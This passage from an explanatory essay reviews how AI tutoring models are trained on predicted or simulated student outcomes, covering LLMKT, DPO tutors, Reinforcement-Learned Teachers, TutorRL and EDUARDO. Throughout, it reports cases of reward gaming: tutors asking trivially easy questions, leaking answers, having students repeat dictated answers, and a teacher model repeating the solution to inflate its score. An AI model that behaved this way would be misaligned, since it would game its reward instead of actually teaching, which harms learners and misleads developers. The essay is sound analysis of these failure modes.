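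Simulated people can fail in a similar way. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports on agents trained to carry out tasks for a simulated user. When that user's replies hardly varied, the agent kept scoring well in training but became less competent when other models played the user. A more varied simulated user reduced the problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users tend to agree with an assistant's errors, so an assistant can learn to win their approval without completing the task. A simulated student with this habit might accept a wrong explanation and report that everything is clear.

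Any attempt to predict how advice affects people has the same difficulty. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) proposes using a language model to predict how an assistant's advice is likely to affect society, and using those predictions as feedback for training. The predictions can't be checked against a product list, and the model can't ignore the advice whose effects it is predicting.

### A learner's rating after the test

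Hindsight might still improve ratings from real students, who could take a test before rating the lesson. But Yan and colleagues documented learners' persistent distrust of interleaving, which gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. In the experiment reported in *Learning concepts and categories* (2008), people studied paintings by different artists, both one artist at a time and mixed together (interleaved). According to *Optimizing Music Learning*, 78% of participants were more accurate after mixed study, but 78% said after the test that studying one artist at a time had been as good or better. At least 56% of participants therefore did better with mixed study but did not rate it higher.

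The wording of the question can matter too. In *Optimizing Music Learning*, a study of musicians' practice schedules, most participants found interleaved practice more useful but still preferred to practice one thing at a time. A developer who asked them which kind of practice was more useful would get a better training signal than one who asked which they preferred, even if the same people answered both questions with the same hindsight.

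Learners can't see what a lesson did for them as directly as a customer can compare a television with a list of requirements. An early abstract of *RLHS* credited the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback". Delay helps the customer because they can see the television's resolution once it arrives. A learner who waits a week without trying another problem has seen no comparable result, and may just remember that the lesson was pleasant.

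The timing of the test also affects what learners conclude from it. In *Why do people overestimate the effectiveness of blocked learning?* (Krasnoff and Overkott, 2022), participants memorized the colors of objects, with similar colors either grouped together or mixed. They expected to remember more from the grouped sequences but did better on the mixed ones in the final test. When they also took a memory test right after each sequence, their expectations followed those results. A quick quiz before the rating could therefore make a learner more confident in the worse method.

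Developers could also show students their scores, but *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* describes attempts to correct such misjudgements as often ineffective. If a developer already has the scores, using them as the reward is simpler. It also avoids another weakness of hindsight ratings, which is that a tutor can change the standard by which learners judge the result. *RLHS* treats people's preferences as fixed, but a tutor could persuade a student that memorizing the steps is all that matters, and the student would then be satisfied with memorizing them. A test of near transfer would still show that the student couldn't solve a new problem.

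Ratings remain useful for things that the test doesn't measure, such as whether the lesson was worth the student's time.

### Objections to rewarding what happens later

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", takes almost the opposite approach to RLHS. It aims to prevent AI systems from gaming a reward through a series of steps that their overseers don't understand. Each action receives its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much it has improved future prospects. The action's actual later consequences do not affect its reward.

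For a tutor, this could mean having an experienced teacher score each hint by how useful she expects it to be. The tutor would gain nothing from spending several turns finding out which question types are on the test and then drilling them, unless the teacher approved of those turns. But the method relies on foresight, which Liang and colleagues distrust. *MONA* accepts this drawback on the grounds that gaming in a single step is easier to deal with.

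The better choice depends partly on who does the judging. A shopper knows less about the televisions than the assistant does, so a false claim easily inflates the rating. A teacher usually knows the subject and isn't the person the hint is meant to help, so her forecast should be harder to inflate than the learner's. Her forecast can still be wrong, and a tutor trained on it would never be rewarded for a method that works for reasons teachers don't recognize. A tutor rewarded for outcomes could find such a method, but it could equally find a flaw in the test and exploit it.

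Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one mode optimized for users' long-term well-being. In response to the objection that this is paternalistic, they propose making the mode optional and letting users choose between an assistant that does the task, one that thinks it through with them and one that challenges them. It makes sense to give users the same choice about when an assistant tries to teach them. Someone in a shop who asks for the price after a 20% discount probably just wants the number, and it would be a mistake to penalize the assistant because that person can't work out the next discount.

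Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that long-term outcomes are noisy and that collecting them can threaten privacy. They reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which affects people's lives in ways that nobody audits. Outcomes are easier to measure in teaching, because schools already give tests, while measuring regret about a personal decision requires contacting the user weeks later.

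They describe three kinds of training signal. The cheapest scores individual replies for features that psychologists associate with good outcomes, and the most expensive compares whole conversations by their outcomes. The third, which falls between them in cost, comes from a model that reads part of a conversation and predicts its outcome. In tutoring, this model would have to read the tutor's words, so developers would need to keep checking its predictions against real results as the tutor changes.

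## Rewards from a model's prediction of the learner's answer

For mathematics tutoring, researchers have already built predictors like the one Anderson and colleagues describe. Developers use the prediction as the reward, so no student, real or simulated, has to take a test. Some of these predictors predict only the learner's next reply, while others predict whether the conversation will succeed or how the learner would do on a later test.

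### Tracing what a learner knows

Educational software has predicted learners' answers for decades. In 1994 Corbett and Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing, which assumes that a learner either has or hasn't mastered a skill, such as adding fractions. The software can't observe mastery directly, so it estimates the probability that the learner has mastered the skill and updates that estimate after every answer.

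Suppose the probability that a learner has mastered a skill is 40%. Learners who have mastered it still slip 10% of the time, and those who haven't guess correctly 20% of the time. If this learner answers correctly, the probability of mastery without a slip was 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability of a lucky guess was 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The probability of mastery therefore rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 75%. The software then allows for the chance that the practice taught the skill. If that happens to 10% of learners who lack it, the estimate becomes 77.5%, and the chance of a correct next answer is about 74%.

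In 2015 Piech and colleagues replaced the separate probabilities with the internal state of a neural network, which is harder to interpret. Both methods need a record of exercises marked right or wrong. A conversation has no such record, and Adak and colleagues note that the evidence of what a student knows is hard to pick out from free-form language.

In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o read whole dialogues, mark each student turn as correct or incorrect, and list the skills the turn required, using the US Common Core school standards. Mathematics teachers who checked a sample found the labels mostly accurate. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to predict whether each student turn would be marked correct.

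The predictor, LLMKT, reads the dialogue up to and including the tutor's latest turn. It estimates the student's mastery of each skill the turn requires, then averages the estimates to get the probability of a correct reply. If the turn requires two skills with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, the prediction is 0.7. Averaging worked better in practice than multiplying the estimates, which would give 0.45, though multiplying seems more natural if the student needs both skills.

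### Training a tutor on the next answer

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025), LLMKT supplies part of the reward for a tutor. The dialogues came from MathDial, a collection in which crowd workers tutored students played by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For each point in a dialogue, the researchers gathered four candidates for the tutor's next turn:

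- the human tutor's original words;
- a turn by GPT-4o, which had instructions to teach well and elicit a correct answer;
- a turn by Llama 3.1 8B, which had only a general instruction to act as a mathematics tutor;
- a turn by the smaller Llama 3.2 3B with the same general instruction, which was often poor and so provided the bad examples that DPO needs.

Each candidate then received two scores. LLMKT estimated the probability, y, that the student's next answer would be correct. GPT-4o judged the teaching, checking whether the turn was accurate, helped the student progress, identified the error, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. It gave an overall mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to a number r between 0 and 1. The combined score was

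s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiment, so both scores counted equally. Two candidates formed a training pair only if their combined scores differed by more than 0.1.

The two scores can rank candidates differently. Suppose a student has to find the original price of a jacket that costs 80 euros after a 20% discount. One candidate is "What is 80 divided by 0.8?" Most students could answer that, so y might be 0.90, but r is only 0.50 because the tutor has done all the reasoning. Another candidate is "What percentage of the original price is left after the discount?" That is better teaching, with r at 0.90, but more students would get it wrong, so y is 0.55.

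With equal weights, the combined scores are 0.70 and 0.725. The difference is too small to form a pair, so the tutor learns nothing from this comparison. If λ were 0.75, the scores would be 0.80 and 0.64, and DPO would train the tutor to ask for the division. If λ were 0.25, the scores would be 0.60 and 0.81, and DPO would train the tutor to ask about the percentage instead.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate about 3,000 of GPT-4o's turns, then trained it with DPO on 9,662 pairs. The table gives average scores on 3,101 tutor turns from dialogues kept out of training.

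| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Teaching mark from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors in MathDial | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The small model's teaching mark was almost as high as GPT-4o's, and the student's predicted chance of answering correctly was one third higher than with GPT-4o. However, LLMKT made the predictions used for both the training reward and the results in the table, and GPT-4o likewise gave the teaching marks used for both. The table shows that DPO can raise these two scores, but not whether students would answer more questions correctly, because a tutor that exploited a flaw in LLMKT would get the same high score.

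LLMKT is also less accurate than its role requires, though Scarlatos and colleagues call it highly accurate. Its AUC on MathDial is 0.76, which means that given one correct and one incorrect student turn picked at random, it rates the correct one as more likely to be correct 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 played the students in MathDial, so this figure measures how well LLMKT predicts a language model's answers.

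The researchers also varied λ, the weight given to LLMKT. Raising it generally increased the predicted chance of a correct answer and lowered the teaching mark. But raising λ from 0.75 to 1, which meant ignoring the teaching mark, did not increase the predicted chance further, and reducing it from 0.25 to 0, which meant ignoring LLMKT, lowered the teaching mark. Each score therefore seems to carry some information that helps with the other.

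### When the tutor chooses the question

One test dialogue shows how the trained tutor gets its high predictions. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has to work out Chloe's profit on 50 dozen. The student has just said that Chloe's profit is $60 a dozen, which is her revenue before subtracting the $50 she paid.

The human tutor replied that the profit wasn't $60 because the strawberries cost her money, and told the student to try again. LLMKT predicted a 33% chance of a correct answer after this reply. GPT-4o calculated the $5 profit on half a dozen and asked the student to calculate the total. The prediction after this reply was 59%. The DPO-trained tutor suggested finding the cost of half a dozen first and asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" The prediction was then 84%.

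A student who replies "25" has shown that they can halve 50. Finding the cost may well be a sensible first step, but the reply doesn't show whether the student now understands the difference between income and profit. GPT-4o gave both this turn and its own full marks for teaching, so the second score provided no protection here.

Knowledge tracing software ordinarily predicts learners' answers to questions from a textbook or an exercise bank. Here, LLMKT predicts the answer to whatever the tutor has just asked, so the tutor can raise its reward by asking something easier.

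Scarlatos and colleagues regard this behavior mainly as a strength. They say their tutor gets higher predictions mainly by setting concrete, manageable tasks, most of which require more than simple arithmetic. A good human tutor also breaks a problem into smaller steps for a struggling student, but eventually wants the student to choose the steps. Rewarding the model for the student's next answer gives it no reason to let that happen.

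Penalizing a tutor for giving away the final answer doesn't solve this. Every tutor in the comparison withheld the answer in at least 90% of turns, so that criterion could hardly separate good tutors from bad ones. It also doesn't penalize a tutor that reveals so much of the solution that the student has only trivial calculations left to do.

People's judgements offer limited reassurance. Two university students ranked turns by the human tutor, GPT-4o and the DPO-trained model at 50 points in ten dialogues, according to how likely each turn was to lead to a correct answer. They did not know who had written which. The DPO-trained model had the best average rank, 1.75, against 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. It also had the highest mark for teaching, and its advantages on both measures were statistically significant.

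However, the two judges hardly agreed. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.06, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, they put any two turns in the same order only about 53% of the time. LLMKT's agreement with the judges was similarly low, at 0.08. LLMKT scored many of the turns as close in quality, which could explain some of the disagreement, but rankings this inconsistent can't confirm its predictions. The researchers name the lack of real students as the study's most significant limitation.

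### Looking ahead to the end of the conversation

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues score the whole conversation with a simulated student, so that questions that help only later still get credit. Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, also consider outcomes beyond the next turn, but they train on recorded dialogues. Their method learns to predict how well each kind of tutoring move will eventually turn out.

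Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the 3,000 original dialogues. In each one, a tutor helped an easily distracted sixth-grader with the same problem about average speed. The reward was 1 if the student solved the problem and −1 if 20 turns passed without a solution.

The researchers then used Claude and two existing classifiers to describe the student at each turn of the conversation with 25 numbers. Most are yes-or-no labels, such as whether the student has gone off topic, seems frustrated or has written an equation. Others count the questions so far or estimate how much mathematical reasoning the student is doing. Claude also classified each tutor turn as one of four moves: instruct, encourage, ask a question or bring the student back to the problem.

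This made the training problem small enough to run without the specialized chips that language models usually need. A function called Q estimates the total future reward from making move a when the student is in state s. Training adjusts Q so that, as closely as possible,

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the student's next state, and the maximum is over the four possible next moves. Encouraging a frustrated student may bring no immediate reward, but it has a high Q if it tends to lead to states from which students solve the problem. During a lesson, the tutor picks the move with the highest Q, and a language model puts that move into words.

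As in the RLHS theorem, γ makes later rewards count for less, and here it was 0.9. Suppose one approach gives a 60% chance of solving the problem on turn 2, and another gives a 90% chance of solving it on turn 8. If the remaining students fail on turn 20, the expected values are about 0.44 and 0.38, so the tutor would choose the quicker approach. That could save a student's time, but it also favors giving more help when the slower approach would have used the extra turns to let the student think.

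Predictions based on recorded dialogues are unreliable for moves that rarely occurred in them. Nam and colleagues therefore used conservative Q-learning, which gives such moves cautious values. They also identified 500 states in which an alternative move seemed promising and had Claude write five continuations for each. Adding these 2,500 dialogues raised the share of dialogues in which the student succeeded from 75% to 83%. The researchers take the rise as a sign that their predictor had found better moves, but they had instructed Claude to continue the new dialogues until the student solved the problem.

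Each tutor then had 300 conversations with a student played by Claude 3 Sonnet. On the problem used in training, students taught by the conservative Q-learning tutors succeeded substantially more often than students taught by a tutor that only had written instructions. The comparison wasn't quite even, because those instructions told the tutor not to give the solution explicitly and the trained tutors' prompt did not. The looser prompt could have let the trained tutors tell students more, but it can't explain the whole improvement, since a tutor that only imitated the original dialogues also used it and did worst.

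The trained tutor lost its advantage on new problems. On seven problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, simulated students solved about 27% with either the trained tutor or the instructed one. They solved 36% with a tutor trained to imitate only the 2,500 added dialogues. On the two problems where this imitating tutor did especially well, it relied much more on direct instruction, which Nam and colleagues acknowledge may not be the best teaching. A later version, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, reports a 50% improvement over prompting on GSM8K, again with simulated students.

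Predicting the result of the whole conversation stops a tutor from earning a reward for every trivial question, because the student has to finish the problem. But the student solves it with the tutor still present, so success is weak evidence that the student could solve it alone.

### Predicting the score on a separate test

In the earlier paper *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024), a language model predicts how a student would score on a separate test after studying a worksheet. The researchers first had models play the student. A model might give a plausible fifth-grader's answer before the lesson, but afterwards it would often answer perfectly, without accounting for the child's limited knowledge. They had more success asking the model to judge the worksheet as a teaching expert would.

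The predictor, GPT-3.5, took as input a description of an eighth-grader, including skill levels from 1 to 5 for setting up and solving systems of equations, followed by the worksheet and a test question. It output the probability that the student would answer correctly. The predicted test score was the average of these probabilities. The same procedure without the worksheet predicted a pre-test score.

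He-Yueya and colleagues tested whether the predictor reproduced two known patterns from experiments with students. Less knowledgeable learners tend to do better after studying worked examples than after only practicing, while more knowledgeable learners do not. Varied problems help people who study worked examples but not those who only practice. GPT-3.5's predictions for 120 imaginary students showed both patterns. Its training data probably described such studies, as the researchers acknowledge, though they used new worksheets on a different topic and did not name the teaching methods. The result suggests that GPT-3.5 had learned some general principles, which is easier than predicting which of two similar worksheets is better.

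The predicted score then served as a reward. GPT-4 was given the best worksheets so far, with their scores, and wrote three new ones, which GPT-3.5 scored. This cycle repeated 19 times. GPT-4 wasn't given the six test questions, so it couldn't simply write worksheets that drilled them. The predicted scores rose and then levelled off. The starting worksheet scored 20, and two later ones printed in the paper scored 34 and 87.

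The worksheet that scored 87 has three problems, each with hints that spell out the equations. The hints might help a beginner, but they leave the student little practice at setting up equations, one of the two skills in question. All three problems also have impossible answers. In the first, a zoo has 29 giraffes and zebras, and the number of giraffes is two more than three times the number of zebras, which gives 6.75 zebras. The second gives 6⅔ VIP seats and the third 10⅔ tulips. On the worksheet that scored 34, one of the four problems has this flaw. A teacher who tried the higher-scoring worksheet in class would notice the impossible answers at once, but GPT-3.5 gave it a high score and GPT-4 learned to write more like it.

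He-Yueya and colleagues also recruited 95 people with teaching experience to compare ten of the worksheets in pairs. After removing those who failed an attention check, they had 270 ratings from 56 people. Teachers' preferences correlated significantly with the predicted scores, although teachers sometimes saw no difference between worksheets that GPT-3.5 scored differently. This support is modest because one of the ten was the starting worksheet, which had a single addition problem about sugar and no system of equations. The ratings also don't measure how much a student would learn, because the teachers, like GPT-3.5, were making predictions.

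### Explanations written for a student model

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) tested their predictions against what learners could do later, but all the learners were language models. They wanted to train better problem-solving models. Developers often do this by having a large model solve problems and training a smaller one to imitate its reasoning. The researchers, at the Japanese company Sakana AI, instead trained a small "Reinforcement-Learned Teacher" to explain solutions it already had.

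The teacher receives a problem and its correct solution, and writes an explanation. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the reward depends on how probable it finds the correct solution. The student doesn't have to produce an answer, because a language model assigns a probability to every token, or short piece of text, that could come next. The reward is

r = r_SS − λ × r_KL

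The first term, r_SS, is the average log probability that the student assigns to the solution's tokens. It is close to 0 when those probabilities are close to 1, and strongly negative when they are very low. On its own, this term would reward a teacher for stating the solution.

The second term, r_KL, discourages this. For each token of the explanation, it compares the probabilities the teacher calculates when given the solution with those the student calculates from the problem and the explanation so far. The difference, called the KL divergence, is large when a step makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer. r_KL is the average of this difference over all the tokens.

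Each term also gives a small weight to its worst token, so that one incomprehensible step in a long explanation still affects the reward. This weight is 0.01, and λ is 3.

Suppose one explanation works through a problem and has an r_SS of −0.10 and an r_KL of 0.05. Another just states the solution and has an r_SS of −0.01 and an r_KL of 0.50. If we ignore the small allowance, the reward is −0.10 − 0.15 = −0.25 for the worked explanation and −0.01 − 1.50 = −1.51 for the bare solution. The worked explanation gets the higher reward, but without the second term the bare solution would.

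Cetin and colleagues ran almost exactly this comparison. When they removed the second term, the teacher learned to game the reward by repeating the solution as its explanation. Student models trained on these texts averaged 34.1% on three difficult tests of mathematics and science, below the 39.2% they scored with no extra training.

The full reward worked much better. The teacher had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and learned from fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. Student models of two sizes then trained on its explanations. For comparison, other students trained on edited reasoning about the same problems from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on the three tests.

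| Student model | No extra training | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Trained on the small teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The differences between the last two columns are small. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the teacher's advantage was one problem out of 30 for both students. Still, the teacher was about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1 and produced training material at least as good as DeepSeek-R1's. That material also helped a student much larger than the model that supplied the reward.

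Another experiment tested whether the reward, which is quick to compute, predicted how well student models did after training. The researchers had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem before its reinforcement learning began, and ranked them by reward. They trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all the second-ranked ones, and so on. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation of more than 0.89 between rank and results.

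### From model learners to people

The main advantage of predicting a learner's answer is that developers can score many more explanations than they could by testing students. Training the Reinforcement-Learned Teacher took 125 steps with 1,024 explanations each, or 128,000 explanations, far more than a group of students could read and be tested on. A probability also gives more information than a pass or fail. If a student fails to solve a problem after either of two explanations, a test scores the explanations equally, but a predictor may show that one raised the chance of success from 2% to 10%. The tutor can then learn from that improvement before any student succeeds.

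However, language models and people use explanations differently. The small teacher's explanations were on average 39% longer than DeepSeek-R1's, and often added more ways to check the answer. A model trains on every word of thousands of explanations, but a tired 13-year-old may give up halfway through one. The second term of the reward has a similar limitation, because a step that a model trained on vast amounts of mathematics can easily predict may still confuse a child.

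The available records also limit what a predictor can learn about people. When Scarlatos, Baker and Lan built LLMKT, they found no large open collection of tutoring dialogues that linked sessions from the same student. A model trained on single conversations can learn which hints come before correct answers, but not which hints still help students a month later.

Researchers could adapt the ranking experiment for people. They would rank several explanations of each problem by predicted reward, give different groups of students differently ranked explanations, and test everyone on new problems without help. If the groups with higher-ranked explanations did better, the reward would be a reasonable starting point for training. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment as training changed the tutor.

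## Rewards from a simulated student's test after the lesson

Developers can give a simulated student a whole lesson and then a test, so they don't have to predict the student's score. Two systems from ETH Zurich do this but use different tests. TutorRL (Dinucu-Jianu et al., 2025) repeats the problem the tutor and student just discussed. EDUARDO (Macina et al., 2026) sets a new problem and hides everything the tutor said. A tutor can therefore raise the test score by giving away the answer in TutorRL, but gains little by doing so in EDUARDO.

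### Retesting on the same problem

TutorRL's tutor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stays the same throughout training and solves about 25% of the problems without help. The student opens half the conversations with an attempt at the problem, and the tutor opens the rest. After at most 16 turns, the student writes eight complete solutions to the same problem with the conversation still in its context. The solve rate is the share of these solutions that are correct.

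Another model judges the conversation. One prompt asks whether the tutor revealed too much, and another asks whether its messages were short and natural and left most of the talking to the student. The judge answers each prompt twice. Its verdict is 1 if all four answers are favorable and 0 otherwise. The reward is

reward = solve rate + (verdict − 1) × λ

A conversation that passes keeps its solve rate as the reward, and one that fails loses λ.

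Suppose the student's solve rate is 95% after a tutor states the solution and 60% after a tutor asks guiding questions, and the judge fails only the conversation that gave the solution away. If λ is 0.2, the reward is 0.75 for stating the solution and 0.60 for guiding, so training will favor stating the solution. If λ is 0.75, the rewards are 0.20 and 0.60, so training will favor guiding. The two rewards are equal when λ is 0.35.

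Mistakes by the judge raise that threshold. All four answers must be favorable, so if a good conversation had an independent 95% chance of getting each one, it would pass only 81% of the time. Suppose the judge fails 90% of the conversations that give away the solution and 20% of those that only guide. Telling then earns 0.95 − 0.9λ on average and guiding earns 0.60 − 0.2λ, so λ has to be above 0.5 for guiding to earn more. These numbers vary with the student, the problems and the judge, so a developer has to find a good λ by trial.

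Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor at each of several settings and tested each one on 500 new problems. A different judge model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, checked whether the tutors gave away answers.

| Tutor | Improvement in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
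| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the leakage, which is direct evidence that a retest on the same problem rewards telling the student the answer. With λ at 1.5, the tutor rarely leaked, and the student still improved almost twice as much as with the untrained tutor. The results for settings in between follow a less clear trend. For example, λ = 0.75 did better than λ = 1.0 on both measures, which may reflect chance differences between training runs.

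Tutors with a low penalty often took shortcuts, such as stating the solution or asking for fragments of the answer like "2+3=?". But very low leakage can mean that the tutor hardly helps. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a tutoring model from Google, leaked in 0.9% of conversations but raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points. When the researchers trained only on the judge's verdict, without the solve rate, the student improved by 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor, so the test contributes something that the judge's verdict does not.

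They also tried a stricter version in which any failed conversation gets a reward of −λ, however well the student does afterwards. With λ at 1.0, this reduced leakage from 18.4% to 5.3%, but it also cut the student's improvement from 24.7 to 12.6 points.

The judge can approve a lesson that is wrong, because neither prompt includes a check of the tutor's mathematics. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one conversation as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone pressed a calculator's square root key instead of its square key and got 9. The student has to find the result the right key would have given. The number entered must have been 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor said the answer was 81 and congratulated the student on working it out alone.

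### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

EDUARDO uses the same student model, but tests it on near transfer. If the lesson was about finding m² − 2m + 1 when m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, the test might ask for r² − 5r + 10 when r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. The same method solves both problems, since each equation gives the value of the expression's first two terms. But the answers are 8 and 14, so remembering the answer from the lesson doesn't help.

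If the tutor had written out the method, the student could copy it during the test and change the numbers, even on a new problem. Macina and colleagues therefore replace every tutor message with the word "hidden". The student's own messages stay visible, so the lesson can help only through what the student wrote. This is meant to reward tutors for getting students to produce the reasoning themselves.

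Before training, the student attempts each test problem 16 times without a lesson. After the lesson, it attempts the problem 16 more times with the masked conversation in view. The two scores give the normalized learning gain, or the plain difference between them if the score fell.

The conversation must also pass two reward gates, which are yes-or-no conditions for counting its gain. One requires everything the tutor says to be correct. The other forbids answer leakage. A judge model votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. The full reward is

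- gain × brevity factor, if the conversation passes both gates and the gain is positive;
- gain, if the conversation passes both gates and the gain is zero or negative;
- −0.2, if the conversation fails either gate.

The brevity factor is 1 if the tutor keeps each message within 150 tokens and its private reasoning within 512 tokens a turn. It falls as the tutor exceeds those limits. For example, if every message were twice the limit, the factor would be 0.5.

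Suppose the student gets 4 of 16 attempts right before the lesson and 7 of 16 afterwards. The gain is (0.4375 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.25, which is also the reward if the tutor was brief and passed the gates. If the tutor's messages were twice the permitted length, the reward would be 0.125. If the tutor named the key method before the student tried anything, the reward would be −0.2. A lesson that passed the gates but lowered the score from 4 to 2 would get −0.125, so a slightly harmful lesson ranks above one that fails a gate.

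Like TutorRL's stricter version, the gates give every failed conversation the same negative reward. However, with the masked test, a tutor gains no advantage from telling the student the answer, so the penalty has none to outweigh. Macina and colleagues could therefore use the same penalty of −0.2 for tutors of four sizes, from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

Some tutors still gamed the reward during development, despite the masking. Some stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put it in a message that stayed visible in the test. Others made empty conversation and were rewarded for progress the student made alone. The judge for the correctness gate is now also instructed to reject tutors that dictate what the student should write or never try to teach.

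### Why telling survives when it doesn't pay

Macina and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor with one part of the design removed each time. The table gives the results on 494 problems held out from training.

| Version | Learning gain on a new problem | Conversations with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Without a new problem in the training test | 0.23 | 47% |
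| Without masking in the training test | 0.24 | 13% |

Removing the gates doubled the leakage but hardly changed the gain. Each gain has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 on either side, so the test can't distinguish a tutor that gives away the solution in most lessons from one that does so in fewer than a third. The untrained model already tends to give away the solution. Without the gates, doing so neither raises nor lowers the reward, so training doesn't discourage it.

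EDUARDO's simulated student gains about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. This is surprising, because the Turkish students who could get answers from GPT Base did worse on their exam than students with no assistant. The reward therefore doesn't capture the harm that makes answer leakage worth preventing, so the gates have to account for it.

The 13% leakage in the last row is not evidence that masking makes a tutor give away answers. That tutor often used up its allowance on private reasoning, so 27% of its messages reached the student empty and couldn't leak anything. The comparison also comes from one model size and one training run per version, and the confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between training runs. The difference between 31% and 61% is still large enough to take seriously, but the small differences in gain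 are not.

The tutors also still do a good deal of telling despite the gates. Leakage fell from 98% to 32% for the 14-billion-parameter tutor, but the largest tutor leaked in 9% of conversations both before and after training. One possible reason is that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B judged the tutors in training, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them in the final tests and may reject messages that Qwen accepts.

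### What the tutor learned to do and stopped doing

To see how training had changed the largest tutor, Macina and colleagues classified its messages in 100 situations taken from real tutoring sessions. They gave the tutor the same plain instructions before and after training, and a different model played the student. Explanations fell from 18.5% of the tutor's moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%.

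In one of these situations, the student had to decide which of two sequences was arithmetic. One grew by adding 2 each time and the other by doubling. The untrained tutor explained which was which and told the student to check option B. The trained tutor asked the student for the key difference between the sequences, and the student explained it.

Macina and colleagues call the increase in requests for justification a discovery, as the reward's definition doesn't include this move. The masked test could still favor it, because a student's explanation of a step remains available during the test. But the tutor's training instructions may also have encouraged it, since they said that students remember best what they "put into their own words" and told the tutor to let students choose the method. Training another tutor with neutral instructions would show how much the reward alone increases these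 requests.

Training also reduced the share of messages asking the student to do independent work to 0.0%. Setting such work is part of support fading, in which the tutor gradually withdraws help until the learner works alone. Practicing without prompts may help a person do better later, when no tutor is there to suggest the next step. But EDUARDO's lesson covers one problem, the test follows immediately, and the student then returns to its original state. The reward therefore doesn't include any benefit that independent practice would have for later problems.

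Independent work may even be a disadvantage in this setup, because it uses some of the limited turns and the student may make a mistake. If the tutor ends the conversation without addressing that mistake, the lesson fails the correctness gate. The student will work alone on the test anyway, so the tutor gains little by arranging independent work earlier.

Developers could reward support fading by making each training episode a series of problems with one test at the end. But the trained tutor sends nine to ten messages per problem, so in a series of five, one score would cover almost 50 messages, making it much harder to assign credit to individual messages. Postponing the test would not help, because the simulated student doesn't forget. As long as it can still see the same conversation, it would score the same next month as today, apart from chance.

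### How noisy a simulated test is

The student's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so 16 attempts give only an estimate of what it can do. In the example with 7 correct answers, if the student's true solve rate is 7/16, the standard deviation of the post-test score is

√(0.4375 × 0.5625 / 16) = 0.124

The gain is the change in score divided by 0.75, so its sampling error is 0.124 / 0.75, or about 0.17. Uncertainty in the pre-test raises the total error to about 0.20, but EDUARDO uses the same stored pre-test score for all conversations about a problem, so the pre-test error matters less when training compares those conversations.

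An error of 0.17 is large compared with the differences between tutors. Macina and colleagues found average gains of 0.19 to 0.29 for all the tutors they considered competent, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. If two lessons had true gains of 0.19 and 0.29, a single post-test of 16 attempts after each would rank them correctly only about two-thirds of the time, and one of 64 attempts would do so about 80% of the time.

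The gain is even noisier on easier problems. If the student already solves a problem 75% of the time, a rise from 12 to 13 correct answers also gives a gain of 0.25, but with a sampling error of 0.39. The formula also enlarges gains but not losses, so on such a problem a lesson with no effect would earn about 0.13 on average through luck. This matters less for EDUARDO because the student solves the new problems only 28% of the time on average, and at that rate this bias adds about 0.02.

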